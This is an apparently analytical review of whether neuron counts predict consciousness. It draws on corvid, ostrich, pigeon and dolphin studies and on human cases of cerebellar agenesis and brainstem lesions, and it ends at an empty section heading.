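*High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) compares three corvid species with pigeons, chickens and ostriches. The ostrich is a useful test because it has the largest brain of any living bird but isn't known for remarkable cognition. The team used four birds of each species and divided one hemisphere of each brain into its parts. They treated the mesopallium and the nidopallium as associative.

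The team published counts for one hemisphere. Doubling them gives these totals:

| Bird | Mass of pallium | Neurons in pallium | Neurons in mesopallium and nidopallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 4.2 g | 817 million | 660 million |
| Carrion crow | 4.3 g | 672 million | 544 million |
| Hooded crow | 4.6 g | 604 million | 476 million |
| Ostrich | 15.0 g | 416 million | 248 million |
| Chicken | 0.9 g | 124 million | 91 million |
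| Pigeon | 0.7 g | 80 million | 62 million |

The rook's total is almost the same as the 820 million that Olkowicz and colleagues found in different rooks. Both teams used the fractionator, so any error built into the method would affect both counts.

An ostrich's pallium is more than three times as heavy as a crow's, but it has only about 27,000 neurons per milligram, compared with 135,000 to 197,000 in the corvids. Only the rook had significantly more pallial neurons than the ostrich in the statistical tests. In the mesopallium and nidopallium, the corvids had at least about twice as many neurons as the ostrich, which fits the team's hypothesis that associative neurons matter most for flexible behaviour.

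The last column probably overstates how many neurons are associative. In the pigeon, the mesopallium and nidopallium make up about 70% of the pallium's mass. If sensory areas account for more than half of the pallium, as Güntürkün and colleagues report, some of the sensory tissue must lie inside those two regions. The comparison between crows and ostriches may still hold, because the same boundaries apply to both, but the totals aren't directly comparable to counts of associative neurons in mammals.

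### Pallial neurons and innovation

In 2022, Sol and colleagues tested whether birds with more neurons behave more inventively. They compared fractionator counts for 111 species with a database of more than 4,400 published reports, taken from 204 ornithology journals, of wild birds eating a new food or finding food in a new way. A report counted if its author had described the behaviour in words such as "novel" or "not noted before". The researchers left out owls, whose habits are hard to observe at night, which left 99 species in the main analysis.

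A simple count of reports would favour birds that people often watch, so the team adjusted for the number of papers on each species, the size of its range, whether it lives in cities or on islands, and whether it migrates. They also allowed for how closely the species are related.

Bird species with more pallial neurons innovated more often, even after controlling for body mass. Neuron counts in the cerebellum predicted innovation less well, and counts in the brainstem predicted it least well. The link with whole-brain neuron count was strongest for new techniques, which are probably harder than trying an unfamiliar food.

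This result is evidence about intelligence, not consciousness. Sol and colleagues define intelligence as solving problems through mental or behavioural flexibility. The result also covers only one kind of behaviour, so Güntürkün and colleagues go too far when they cite it as showing that pallial counts are the best predictors of "complex cognition".

A neuron count may predict some of a bird's abilities better than others. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017) reports that a raven has 17 times as many pallial neurons as a pigeon. Yet pigeons can learn to tell four-letter English words from misspelled ones, and they judge numbers of objects much as monkeys do. They differ from crows mainly in that they need more trials to learn a task and have more trouble applying a rule to new examples. Extra neurons may therefore have more effect on how quickly and flexibly a bird learns than on whether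 it can learn a task at all.

Comparisons between birds and apes also complicate a simple link between neuron count and ability. Ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a standard set of primate tests, except those of spatial skill. Yet a chimpanzee has about 7.4 billion cortical neurons, six times the raven's pallial count. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller for associative neurons, since corvids have roughly as many as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex. They admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons elsewhere.

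### Why packing matters

Dense packing lets a light brain hold many neurons, which helps an animal that has to fly. It may also let the neurons exchange signals faster. Dicke and Roth (2015), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, argue that differences in intelligence among mammals depend on the combined effect of the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them, and how fast their fibres conduct signals. They call the result "information processing capacity".

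The time t that a signal takes to travel along a fibre is

t = d / v

where d is the length of the fibre and v is the speed of conduction. Denser packing shortens d. If neurons were evenly spaced, the distance s between neighbours would be

s = (1 / ρ)^(1/3)

where ρ is the number of neurons per cubic millimetre. A milligram of brain tissue takes up about one cubic millimetre, so the rook's pallium, with 197,000 neurons per milligram, has a spacing of about 17 micrometres. The minke whale's cortical grey matter has 2,367 per milligram, which gives about 75 micrometres. The whale's neurons are more than four times as far apart.

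The difference in distance is larger for signals that cross the whole structure. One hemisphere of the rook's pallium has the volume of a cube about 13 millimetres wide, while one hemisphere of the minke whale's cortex, including the white matter, has the volume of a cube about 100 millimetres wide. At an illustrative speed of one metre per second, a signal would cross the first cube in about 13 milliseconds and the second in about 100. Real fibres don't run straight across a cube, so these times show only the scale of the difference.

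Dicke and Roth suggest that corvids and parrots might be highly intelligent despite their tiny brains because they have relatively many small, densely packed neurons. They rank humans first in information processing capacity, followed by great apes and then monkeys. They place whales and elephants well below monkeys because of their thin cortex, sparse neurons and slow conduction. Faster fibres can make up for the longer distances signals travel in a large brain, but Dicke and Roth think this does not happen in whales and elephants.

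Their ranking of whales depends partly on the disputed counts. The slice counts for pilot whales gave about 31,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, 13 times the fractionator's figure for the minke. If the pilot whale figure is right, low neuron density is a much weaker reason to rank those whales below monkeys.

Birds' advantage in processing speed is less certain than their advantage in neuron numbers. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the 2016 counts, says only that small, densely packed neurons "may" make communication easier and processing faster. Thin fibres usually conduct more slowly than thick ones, which could cancel part of the gain from shorter distances. But birds have body temperatures of 40 to 42°C, and Güntürkün and colleagues note that warmth speeds conduction.

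Sol and colleagues found that innovation was less common in birds with denser neurons. But density falls as brains grow, and the birds with the most neurons tend to have larger brains, so this doesn't show that density is harmful. For this reason, Kverková and colleagues argue that density is informative only when compared with the density expected for a brain of that size. Still, Sol and colleagues' result suggests that dense packing helps birds mainly by giving them more neurons.

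### Four brains compared

The ranking of a raven, a capuchin monkey, a minke whale and a human depends on the measure used. The whale figures in the table come from the fractionator, a method that estimates the total number of cells by counting those in a sample of the tissue.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 2,684 g (1st) | 57.5 billion (2nd) | 3.2 billion (2nd) |
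| Human | about 1,500 g (2nd) | 86 billion (1st) | 16 billion (1st) |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g (3rd) | 3.7 billion (3rd) | 1.14 billion (4th) |
| Raven | 14 g (4th) | 2.2 billion (4th) | 1.20 billion (3rd) |

The whale has the heaviest brain, but humans have more neurons, both in the whole brain and in the pallium. The raven has more neurons than the capuchin only in the pallium, and by just 5%. Individuals of one species can differ by far more than that, so the two pallial counts are best treated as equal. The macaw is a clearer case, with about 70% more pallial neurons than the capuchin in a brain less than half as heavy.

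The gaps between species change even more than their order. The minke whale's brain is about 190 times as heavy as the raven's, but it has only 26 times as many neurons, and fewer than three times as many in the pallium. The higher, stereological count of 12.8 billion neurons in the minke's cortex raises the pallial ratio to about 11.

The choice of count also affects which animals make a fair comparison. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) matched macaws with squirrel monkeys, at just over 3 billion neurons each, and grey parrots with owl monkeys, at about 1.5 billion. Eighty-three people read anonymous descriptions of how these animals behave in the wild. On balance, they judged the two animals with more neurons more intelligent, largely because those animals use tools, and favoured neither birds nor primates overall. But the pairs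 match only on whole-brain counts. The grey parrot has about 850 million pallial neurons and the owl monkey about 440 million, so the survey can't show that birds and primates with equal pallial counts are equally intelligent.

A threshold for consciousness also depends on which neurons are counted. If ravens are conscious, the threshold can be no higher than about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium or 2.2 billion in the whole brain.

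## What evidence is there that whales and birds are conscious?

The most direct evidence for birds comes from an experiment on two carrion crows, in which the activity of single neurons followed what the birds reported seeing. For whales, nearly all the evidence comes from bottlenose dolphins, and most of it concerns self-recognition and intelligence. No one has run comparable experiments on minke whales, the species with the most reliable neuron count.

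### Two crows and a faint grey square

Nieder and colleagues looked for brain activity that depends on what an animal perceives rather than on what is in front of it. If a light is faint enough, an animal detects it on some occasions and misses it on others, whereas it sees a bright light every time. Because the faint light is the same each time, any difference in brain activity between detections and misses must come from the animal.

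The researchers tested two hand-raised male crows, each a year old. A trial began when the crow held its head still in front of a dark screen. A grey square then appeared for 300 milliseconds in half of the trials, while the screen stayed black in the rest. The researchers set the squares' brightness for each crow so that it reported seeing the two faintest about half of the time and the two brightest almost every time.

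The crow then waited two and a half seconds until a red or blue cue told it how to answer:

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| Crow saw a square | Move head | Hold still |
| Crow saw no square | Hold still | Move head |

The crows got food for correct answers. Nieder (2021) explains in *Consciousness without cortex* that the cue separated perception from movement. During the delay, a crow that had seen the square couldn't know whether it would have to move, so activity that reflected the sighting couldn't be preparation for a particular movement.

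While the crows did the task, the team recorded 480 neurons in the prefrontal-like NCL, 174 in one bird and 306 in the other. Of these, 262 fired differently when the crow reported a bright square than when it correctly reported a blank screen. These neurons might simply have been responding to light, so the more important test was whether they also fired differently when the crow reported a faint square than when it missed one.

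In *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, Wagener and Nieder report that the activity of 21 of 155 neurons varied with the crow's answer around the time of the square. During the delay, 47 of 165 did, compared with about eight expected by chance. Some neurons are counted in both groups. Across the whole population, activity at first depended mainly on how bright the square was, and later on what the crow was going to report.

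To measure how closely a neuron followed the answer, the researchers used its choice probability:

CP = P(r₁ > r₂)

Here r₁ is the neuron's firing rate in a randomly chosen trial with the answer for which it usually fires more, and r₂ is its rate in a randomly chosen trial with the other answer. A neuron scores 0.5 if its firing rate is unrelated to the answer and 1 if its firing rate perfectly separates the two answers.

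The delay neurons averaged about 0.65 for faint squares, almost as high as the 0.67 or 0.68 they reached for bright squares against blank screens. But the researchers selected these neurons because they passed both comparisons, which inflates both figures. The crows' false alarms, when they reported a square on a blank screen, are a better test because they weren't used to select the neurons. The averages there were 0.54 and 0.56, only slightly above chance. Nieder's claim that such responses "reliably predicted" what the crows perceived is too strong for any one of these neurons.

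Groups of neurons did better. The researchers trained a statistical classifier on the firing rates from faint squares that the crows had reported or missed. It could then tell bright squares from blank screens, most accurately just after the square appeared and again at the end of the delay. The same pattern of activity therefore seems to accompany a "yes" whether the square is faint or bright.

### Neurons for an empty screen

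Researchers had generally assumed that neurons become active when an animal perceives something and stay at rest when it doesn't. Wagener and Nieder reanalyzed the 2020 recordings and found both "yes" neurons, which fired more when the crow was going to report a square, and "no" neurons, which fired more when it was going to report none. During the delay, there were 19 "yes" neurons and 28 "no" neurons. Around the time of the square, "no" neurons outnumbered "yes" neurons by 17 to 3. The "yes" neurons responded sooner, after 179 milliseconds on average, compared with 408 for the "no" neurons.

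This was a new analysis of old data, so it adds no birds to the evidence. The result may also reflect the task more than the crows' experience. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, point out that the crows had learned to report absence as well as presence, so they had to remember an empty screen. A crow with nothing to gain from noticing an empty screen might not have a signal for it. Some of the difference also comes from "no" neurons firing below their resting rate when the crow saw a square.

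### Pigeons and an ambiguous display

Some pictures seem to change as people look at them, even though the pictures stay the same. The usual example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip in depth. Vetter, Averbeck and Stadler (2006), in *Horizontal-vertical preferences in human and pigeon visual fields*, tested five pigeons with a moving display that has the same property, following up an experiment from 2000.

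Their display had four lights arranged in a rectangle. One diagonal pair lit up, then the other, over and over. People see two dots moving from side to side, then after a while up and down, then from side to side again.

The pigeons first learned from unambiguous displays to peck one half of a key when lights moved horizontally and the other half when the lights moved vertically. Once a bird was right 90% of the time, the researchers showed it the ambiguous display for two minutes at a time, without rewarding either answer. All five birds switched back and forth between the two answers.

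All five pigeons spent longer at a time on "vertical" than on "horizontal" when the rectangle was two and a half times as wide as it was high, and the reverse when it was only 0.4 times as wide as it was high. People shift in the same direction, because we tend to see a light as jumping to its nearest neighbour. People see the two motions equally often when the width is about 0.62 times the height, while the pigeons' balance point was close to a square.

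Vetter and colleagues conclude that the switching wasn't random and that perception drove it. Their case that it wasn't random is convincing. Their case for perception is less convincing, because a pigeon unsure which answer to give might also alternate, and might stay longer with whichever answer seemed likelier. Recording from neurons during the task would help, as would testing binocular rivalry by showing each eye a different picture. Researchers have done this in monkeys, but Maldarelli and Güntürkün report that no one has yet tried it in birds.

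### Mirrors

In the mark test, researchers let an animal get used to a mirror and then put a mark on a part of its body that it can see only in the reflection. If the animal uses the mirror to examine the mark, they conclude that it recognises itself.

Dolphins have no hands to touch a mark with, so researchers have to judge from their body position whether they are using a mirror to look at it. Reiss and Marino (2001), in *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin*, tested two males at the New York Aquarium. They drew on the dolphins' skin with black ink on some occasions and only pretended to on others, and reported that the dolphins used the mirror to look at the marked places. But observers can't easily be certain what a twisting dolphin is looking at. Loth and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, put visible dye around one of each dolphin's eyes and transparent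 dye around the other, so that both sides felt the same. The dolphins turned the visibly marked side to the mirror. They showed no extra interest in a marked companion.

According to Maldarelli and Güntürkün, magpies and Indian house crows are the only corvids that have clearly tried to reach the mark in the mirror test, and some researchers dispute the magpie result. Many other corvids failed the test, including the carrion crow, the species Nieder and colleagues used for their recordings.

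Failing the mirror test is weak evidence that an animal lacks consciousness or self-awareness. In one study, only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to 6 years passed, compared with 60 to 85% of Western middle-class children at 20 months. No one would conclude from this that the Kenyan children had no experiences, or even no sense of themselves.

Birds that fail the mark test can still treat a reflection differently from another bird. A rooster that sees a predator usually calls out if other chickens are around and keeps quiet if it is alone. Hillemacher and colleagues (2023), whose work Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe, put a rooster in an arena and moved the shadow of a bird of prey across the ceiling. The rooster called when it could see another rooster through a glass panel. It stayed silent when a mirror replaced the glass, even with the other rooster hidden behind it. Perhaps the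 rooster noticed that the reflection moved exactly when it did.

An animal could have experiences, such as seeing colours or feeling pain, without being able to recognise itself in a mirror. Passing the mirror test is evidence of consciousness only if we assume that an animal needs experience to recognise itself, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Body parts and uncertain tones

Herman and colleagues (2001) studied a dolphin's knowledge of herself by teaching her gestures that stood for nine parts of her body. When a trainer signalled a part, the dolphin could display it or use it to touch an object, including in combinations she hadn't practised. She evidently had some flexible way of representing her own body.

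Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The uncertain response in the bottlenosed dolphin*, tested whether one dolphin could judge if it knew an answer. The dolphin had to make one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. A third response let it decline the trial and move on to an easier one. It declined mostly when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. People did the same and said they felt unsure.

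*The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) cites the proposal that only two kinds of cognition need consciousness: attending to a stimulus so as to report it later, and monitoring one's own mental processes. The crow experiment is evidence of the first in birds, and the tone experiment is evidence of the second in a dolphin. However, the dolphin had many chances to learn that tones near 2,100 hertz often led to errors and delays, so it might have been avoiding those tones without monitoring its own mental processes.

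### Sleeping with half a brain

Dolphins sleep with one hemisphere at a time. Recordings of electrical activity, which began in the 1970s, show the slow waves of deep sleep on one side of the brain while the other side looks awake. The dolphin can keep swimming and surfacing to breathe, often with one eye open. After some time, the two sides switch. Some birds, such as mallards, can also sleep like this.

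Fitch and colleagues suggest that research on animal consciousness could begin with sleep, by asking when an individual is conscious and what mechanisms support that state. People woken from deep sleep, when the brain produces slow waves, often report experiencing nothing. If slow waves mean the same in dolphins, a dolphin with one hemisphere asleep might have experiences that depend only on the other.

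Dolphins can stay alert for days. Branstetter and colleagues (2012) had two dolphins use echolocation to watch for simulated targets day and night. Both did so for five days with very few errors, and one kept going for fifteen. It is reasonable to infer that their brain hemispheres took turns sleeping, but the team didn't record brain activity.

If dolphins are conscious when fully awake and remain so when one hemisphere is asleep, then half of their cortex is enough for consciousness. That half would have about 900 million neurons, based on the scaling rule's prediction of 1.8 billion cortical neurons for a bottlenose dolphin. One-hemisphere sleep isn't itself a marker of consciousness, since a dolphin might in principle feel nothing with either hemisphere.

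### How clever are dolphins?

Manger (2006) argued that whales evolved large brains to generate heat. In his account, brain size increased as the oceans cooled during the Oligocene, roughly 34 to 23 million years ago, and the abundant glia in whale brains help produce this heat. He also argued that dolphins and other whales are considerably less intelligent than most people think.

Marino, Butti and colleagues (2008), in *A claim in search of evidence*, replied that whales have large brains because social life and their surroundings favoured complex cognition. In a 2013 review, *Questioning the interpretations of behavioral observations of cetaceans*, Manger argued that the behavioural research doesn't support a special intellectual status for whales.

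Tests with mirrors, gestures and tones show that dolphins can do things that few other animals have managed in the laboratory. But the mirror study used only two dolphins and the others one each, and these animals had a great deal of training or long experience of captivity. Samples this small can show what some dolphins are able to do, but not how dolphins rank among mammals.

This dispute matters much less for whether whales are conscious, because a whale could still feel pain even if its brain grew large to keep warm. If Manger is right, we can't infer that whales have rich experience from their intelligence or brain size, but the ordinary reasons for thinking that mammals are conscious still apply to them.

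Baleen whales have hardly featured in these experiments because they are too big to keep in captivity and train for thousands of trials. The first direct measurement of a baleen whale's hearing appeared only in 2024, after researchers briefly held two young minkes off Norway. Scientists study baleen whales' behaviour mainly by watching, tagging and recording them at sea. These methods don't let them compare a stimulus that a whale detects with an identical one that it misses.

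### Is a decision the same as an experience?

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, accepts the crow results but denies that they are evidence of consciousness. Gutfreund argues that the crows were deciding whether to act on the rule for "square" or the rule for "no square", not reporting an experience, and that the neurons in the NCL reflected that decision. On this view, an animal could make such a decision without feeling anything.

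Gutfreund adds that brain activity should differ between identical stimuli in any perceptual decision, because the same evidence can lead to different decisions. Researchers have found similar activity in other species without claiming that it showed consciousness. If such activity were enough to show consciousness, almost every animal that acts would count as conscious, because all of them combine unreliable sensory information with their own internal states.

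The "no" neurons fit this interpretation well, because a brain choosing between two answers needs to keep track of both, whether or not seeing an empty screen involves any conscious experience.

Gutfreund praises the delayed cue for separating the decision from the movement, but notes that it doesn't separate the decision from the experience. He also doesn't think it helps to say that the crows have only access consciousness. He argues that if the term doesn't imply experience, it would apply to any system that uses information adaptively. He concludes that the problem can't be solved, because observing behaviour and brains will never show whether an animal feels anything.

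The University of Tübingen first presented the experiment to the public very differently. In its press release *Tuebingen researchers show conscious processes in birds brains for the first time*, Nieder says that, "in any case", differently structured brains can produce conscious experience.

Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, are strongly inclined to believe that all mammals and birds are conscious, but they too find the crow experiment inconclusive. Their main worry is that unconscious vision may have guided the crows' responses. A stop signal that people don't consciously see can still hold back their movements, much as the crows learned to hold still. The two crows had also completed about 26,000 and 41,000 training trials, so the response might have become automatic.

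The delay makes an unconscious decision less likely. The crows had to remember the information for two and a half seconds and then combine it with a rule they couldn't predict. Crump and Birch cite evidence that people can link events across gaps of this length only when they consciously perceive the events. But Gutfreund cites research on working memory without consciousness, so the delay doesn't rule out an unconscious decision.

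### What could count as evidence?

Gutfreund's argument is strongest against anyone who takes the crow experiment as proof. It is weaker against the claim that the experiment is evidence. One can write the difference as

odds after = odds before × P(E | conscious) / P(E | not conscious)

where the odds are those that the animal is conscious, and E is the result. Gutfreund holds that unconscious decisions are "equally consistent" with the data. If that means the result is just as likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. If conscious animals are more likely to produce the result, the odds go up, even though an unconscious animal could have produced it too.

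The only direct information about that fraction comes from humans. People who can retain information about a faint stimulus and use it flexibly are usually aware of the stimulus. Someone who thinks humans are a fair guide to other animals should therefore put the fraction above 1. Gutfreund replies that this assumes what we want to find out, which is whether an animal that responds like a human also feels as a human does. He attributes the temptation to think so to anthropomorphism, which he considers sensible in decisions about animal welfare but no substitute for scientific reasoning.

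But a standard that strict would also cast doubt on research on people. When a person presses a button to report a faint light, or says "I saw it", an experimenter observes only a decision and a movement. We accept the report because we assume that other people are like us in the relevant ways. That assumption is much safer for people than for crows, but in both cases we are inferring consciousness from similarity.

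Fitch and colleagues give another reason to resist the agnostic conclusion. They doubt that an animal could really do everything a conscious animal does while feeling nothing, an idea that comes from a thought experiment. If experience evolved because it does something useful, an animal without it should be unable to do that thing. For example, if animals learn to avoid places where they were hurt because pain feels bad, an animal without that feeling wouldn't learn to avoid them. On this approach, behaviour can be evidence of experience, but researchers first have to find out what experience does, and they haven't agreed on that.

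### Many markers together

Since any one behaviour might occur without conscious experience, Crump and Birch recommend looking for many that occur together. Their proposal starts from an experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) on four rhesus macaques and 145 people. A cue flashed on one side of a screen, and then a target appeared on the other. When the cue lasted long enough to see clearly, both species learned to look away from it and found the target faster. When it lasted only a few hundredths of a second, they looked towards it and found the target more slowly. The people said they hadn't seen the brief cues.

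A longer cue is also a stronger signal, which could explain why it is easier to learn from. To test this, Crump and Birch propose varying the duration and looking for a sudden change in performance. If a monkey's performance jumped when the cue reached 50 milliseconds, researchers could test whether several other abilities also jump at that duration. These would be abilities that seem to depend on awareness in people, such as linking events across a delay, adjusting when a rule reverses, and using information from one sense in another. If they all changed at the same point, signal strength alone would be a less plausible explanation, and a distinct kind of processing would be a more plausible one. Crump and Birch thought in 2022 that research hadn't reached this stage, except perhaps with primates.

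The evidence for birds is so far less unified. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests of mood in which an animal is given a signal halfway between one that means a reward and one that means none. An animal in a good mood tends to respond as if a reward is likely. New Caledonian crows were more optimistic in this sense after using tools, and ravens were more pessimistic after watching a companion in a bad mood. Several corvids can also learn repeatedly that one signal no longer predicts a reward and another now does. Veit and colleagues warn that the mechanism behind the mood results is unknown, and they have little evidence on how corvids weigh competing needs.

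Several results together are stronger evidence of consciousness if they are independent. If four independent results each double the odds that crows are conscious, together they multiply the odds by 16. If all four depend on a single ability, such as learning quickly, together they might little more than double the odds. This concern applies particularly to corvids and dolphins, because researchers have tended to study them for their intelligence. Tests of mood or pain would probably add more evidence than another test of problem-solving.

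### How secure is the premise?

A group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024. Its signatories see strong scientific support for conscious experience in nonhuman mammals and birds, but only a realistic possibility of it in the remaining vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Veit and colleagues think the field is approaching a consensus on mammals and birds, though their own paper assumes that corvids are conscious and doesn't argue for it. The declaration is a useful record of expert opinion, but it contains no new test, and it covers whales only because they are mammals.

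The animals with the best evidence of experience aren't always those with the best neuron counts:

| Animal | Most direct evidence | Neurons in pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Carrion crow | Neurons that follow the bird's report of a faint square | 672 million |
| Pigeon | Switching between two answers to one display | 80 million |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Use of mirrors and of an "unsure" response | No sound count (about 1.8 billion predicted) |
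| Minke whale | None of its own, only inference from other mammals | 3.2 billion |

The premise that crows are conscious is fairly secure. The experiment used only two birds and can't rule out unconscious decisions, but the delay, the changing rule and the evidence from other corvids all make consciousness the better explanation. The case for pigeons is less certain. Their switching is suggestive, and the general plan of their brains is so similar to that of crows that it would be surprising if one were conscious and the other felt nothing. But an argument that depends on pigeons being conscious is weaker than one that depends only on crows.

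The case for consciousness is stronger for bottlenose dolphins than for crows or minke whales, although the dolphin experiments are no better than the crow experiment. Dolphins have the same basic brain structures as other mammals, including a cortex, so the case depends less on any one experiment. Minke whales share those structures. Since whales descend from land mammals, minkes would be unconscious only if their ancestors had lost consciousness at some point or if land mammals never had it.

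By the fractionator count, the minke whale has nearly twice as many cortical neurons as the rhesus macaque, which has about 1.7 billion. If minkes lost consciousness because their cortex has too few neurons, as a supporter of a cortical threshold might argue, then macaques would fall below the threshold too, even though they are the nonhuman animals with the best experimental evidence of consciousness.

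## Do neuron counts predict consciousness within the human brain?

Neuron counts predict consciousness poorly within the human brain. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, yet people can lose it or be born without it and still be conscious. Damage to a small part of the brainstem can cause a coma. Many people in these cases can describe their experiences, so the evidence doesn't depend on interpreting animal behaviour.

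### Living without a cerebellum

Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness* that people who lose part or nearly all of the cerebellum to a stroke or injury slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but don't complain that their consciousness is lost or diminished.

A few people are born without a cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes an accountant who sought help at 55 for worsening back pain. Doctors had diagnosed her with cerebral palsy when she was two, but nobody had ever scanned her brain. She had always had poor balance and had broken bones in falls. Her voice was flat, hoarse and slurred, and she misjudged the reach of her movements, but her strength and sensation were normal. A CT scan showed fluid where the cerebellum should have been. An MRI scan confirmed that she had no cerebellum and that the pons, a part of the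 brainstem that normally connects with it, was underdeveloped.

A woman who tells her doctors how her pain has changed over the years is as clear a case of a conscious person as any. If the rest of her brain was typical, subtracting the cerebellum's neurons from the human average gives her total:

86 billion − 69 billion = 17 billion

No one has counted her neurons, so this is only an estimate. But it is far below 62 billion, the lowest human total that Goriely lists, and it implies that any whole-brain threshold for consciousness is at most about 17 billion. If ravens are conscious, that limit is even lower.

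Other people with this condition have been more severely affected. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment and a 26-year-old woman with mild impairment. Both had a small remnant of the cerebellum. The 48-year-old man in *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) had serious delays in movement, thinking and emotional development when he was young, but improved over the years. Boyd's *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* describes H.C., who died in 1939 at 76. Anatomists dissecting his body discovered by chance that he had no cerebellum.

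These cases are rare, and some reports describe the patients' abilities better than others. The cases are good evidence that the cerebellum affects thinking as well as movement, but nothing in them suggests that any of these patients lacked conscious experience.

### Small lesions with large effects

*A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) reports that the lesions most damaging to consciousness are in some of the smallest and oldest parts of the brain. In one of the studies Coppola reviews, Parvizi and Damasio examined patients whose only detectable damage was in the brainstem. Those who lost consciousness had damage to both sides of the pons, or to both sides of the upper pons and the midbrain. The brain has only about a billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, so a lesion like this destroys at most around 1% of the brain's neurons.

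The role of the thalamus in consciousness is harder to assess. The thalamus relays signals between the cortex and the rest of the brain. In another study, strokes that damaged both the brainstem and the thalamus severely altered consciousness, while strokes that damaged only the thalamus had milder effects.

Small lesions of the cortex usually change what a person experiences without ending experience. Coppola describes 11 patients with stroke damage to the precuneus, an area towards the back of the cortex's inner surface, on one side of the brain. Their symptoms included confusion, failing to recognise themselves and feeling that a limb was fading or wasn't their own. The damage that causes blindsight likewise affects only part of a person's visual experience.

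The accountant is conscious with about 17 billion neurons, while someone in a coma from a brainstem lesion has about 85 billion and is unconscious. No whole-brain threshold fits both, because it would have to be below 17 billion and above 85 billion.

A supporter of the threshold could reply that some unresponsive patients are conscious. Tononi and Koch accept that a patient who can't move or speak is probably conscious if the right brain areas become active when someone gives them an instruction. But the threshold would hold only if every patient in a brainstem coma were conscious without showing it.

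The supporter could also say that the patient's brain is still capable of consciousness and that the lesion has only switched it off. This is a reasonable description of the brainstem's role, which many neuroscientists regard as a background condition for consciousness, like a power supply for the cortex. If so, consciousness requires a working brainstem as well as enough neurons, and the sufficiency claim is false.

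### Separate modules and two-way connections

Tononi and Koch think the cerebellum contributes little to consciousness because of how its neurons are connected. It consists largely of small modules that work in parallel, and what happens in one has little effect on most of the others. Signals enter through granule cells, which make up nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons, then pass to Purkinje cells and leave through clusters of neurons deep inside it. By contrast, dense connections run in both directions within the cortex and between the cortex and the thalamus, so each area influences many others and they influence it in return.

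A simple calculation shows how much this can matter when the number of neurons stays the same. Among n neurons, the number of pairs that could affect each other is

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

A single network of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 possible pairs. If we divide the same neurons into 100 separate modules of 10, each module has 45 possible pairs, for a total of 4,500. Real neurons connect with a small fraction of the others, so these numbers illustrate the principle and don't describe either structure.

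Tononi and Koch's explanation comes from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a whole. In the published version of their paper (2015), they add that even a complex network is not conscious if signals flow through it only one way.

The cerebellum fits this account well, but it is weak evidence for the theory as a whole. It differs from the cortex in its cell types, inputs and functions, and any of these differences might explain why people such as the accountant can be conscious without a cerebellum.

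### Does the cerebellum contribute anyway?

Coppola argues that researchers have dismissed the cerebellum too quickly. When they compare brain scans of conscious people with scans of people under anaesthesia or with severe brain injuries, they repeatedly find differences in the cerebellum as well as the cortex. They often mention the cerebellar differences only briefly or leave them to the supplementary material.

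A difference like this is a correlation, and Coppola gives several possible explanations. The cerebellum might help produce consciousness. Its activity might also change because the cortex, which it exchanges signals with, has changed. Or the activity might come from things people do while conscious, such as making decisions and letting their minds wander.

Experiments that alter the cerebellum give more direct evidence of cause and effect. Magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum can affect how well people judge motion or remember a visual sequence, and a meta-analysis of 44 studies found a medium-sized effect on the accuracy of perception. *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state* reports an experiment that used light to control Purkinje cells during anaesthesia. Activating the cells sped up recovery from a deeply suppressed pattern of brain activity,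 and inhibiting them slowed it down. The researchers call this recovery of consciousness, but they describe a change in electrical activity, and the cerebellum may only have helped to wake the cortex.

Damage to the cerebellum later in life can be more disruptive than being born without one. One 38-year-old had hallucinations and uncontrollable outbursts of emotion after surgeons removed a tumour from the cerebellum. Other people with damage confined to the cerebellum have trouble with planning, working memory and emotion. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, consider its role in cognition firmly established but its exact contribution still unknown.

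All this is good evidence that a normal cerebellum helps shape what a person perceives and feels. It doesn't show that consciousness depends on the cerebellum, and Coppola agrees that the cases of people born without one suggest it doesn't.

Alternatively, the cerebellum might have experiences of its own. Rethink Priorities has examined the idea that a brain contains conscious subsystems whose experiences the person cannot access. If the cerebellum were one of these subsystems, people could not report its experiences, and patients who lost their cerebellum would not notice that those experiences had stopped.

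Even integrated information theory may allow for something like this. According to *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, Tononi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that loops of neurons in the cerebellum might form small entities separate from the main conscious one. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* objects that the theory requires such entities not to overlap with the main one, which is hard to reconcile with the brain's many interconnections. This objection seems hasty, since two networks can exchange signals without sharing neurons.

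Patients' reports can neither rule out nor support hidden experiences in the cerebellum. Its large number of neurons isn't independent evidence for them either, because whether large numbers of neurons produce experience is the point in dispute. If such experiences did exist, a whole-brain neuron count might give some indication of how much experience there is in a brain, but it would still be a poor guide to whether the person is conscious.

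### The same neurons, asleep or anaesthetised

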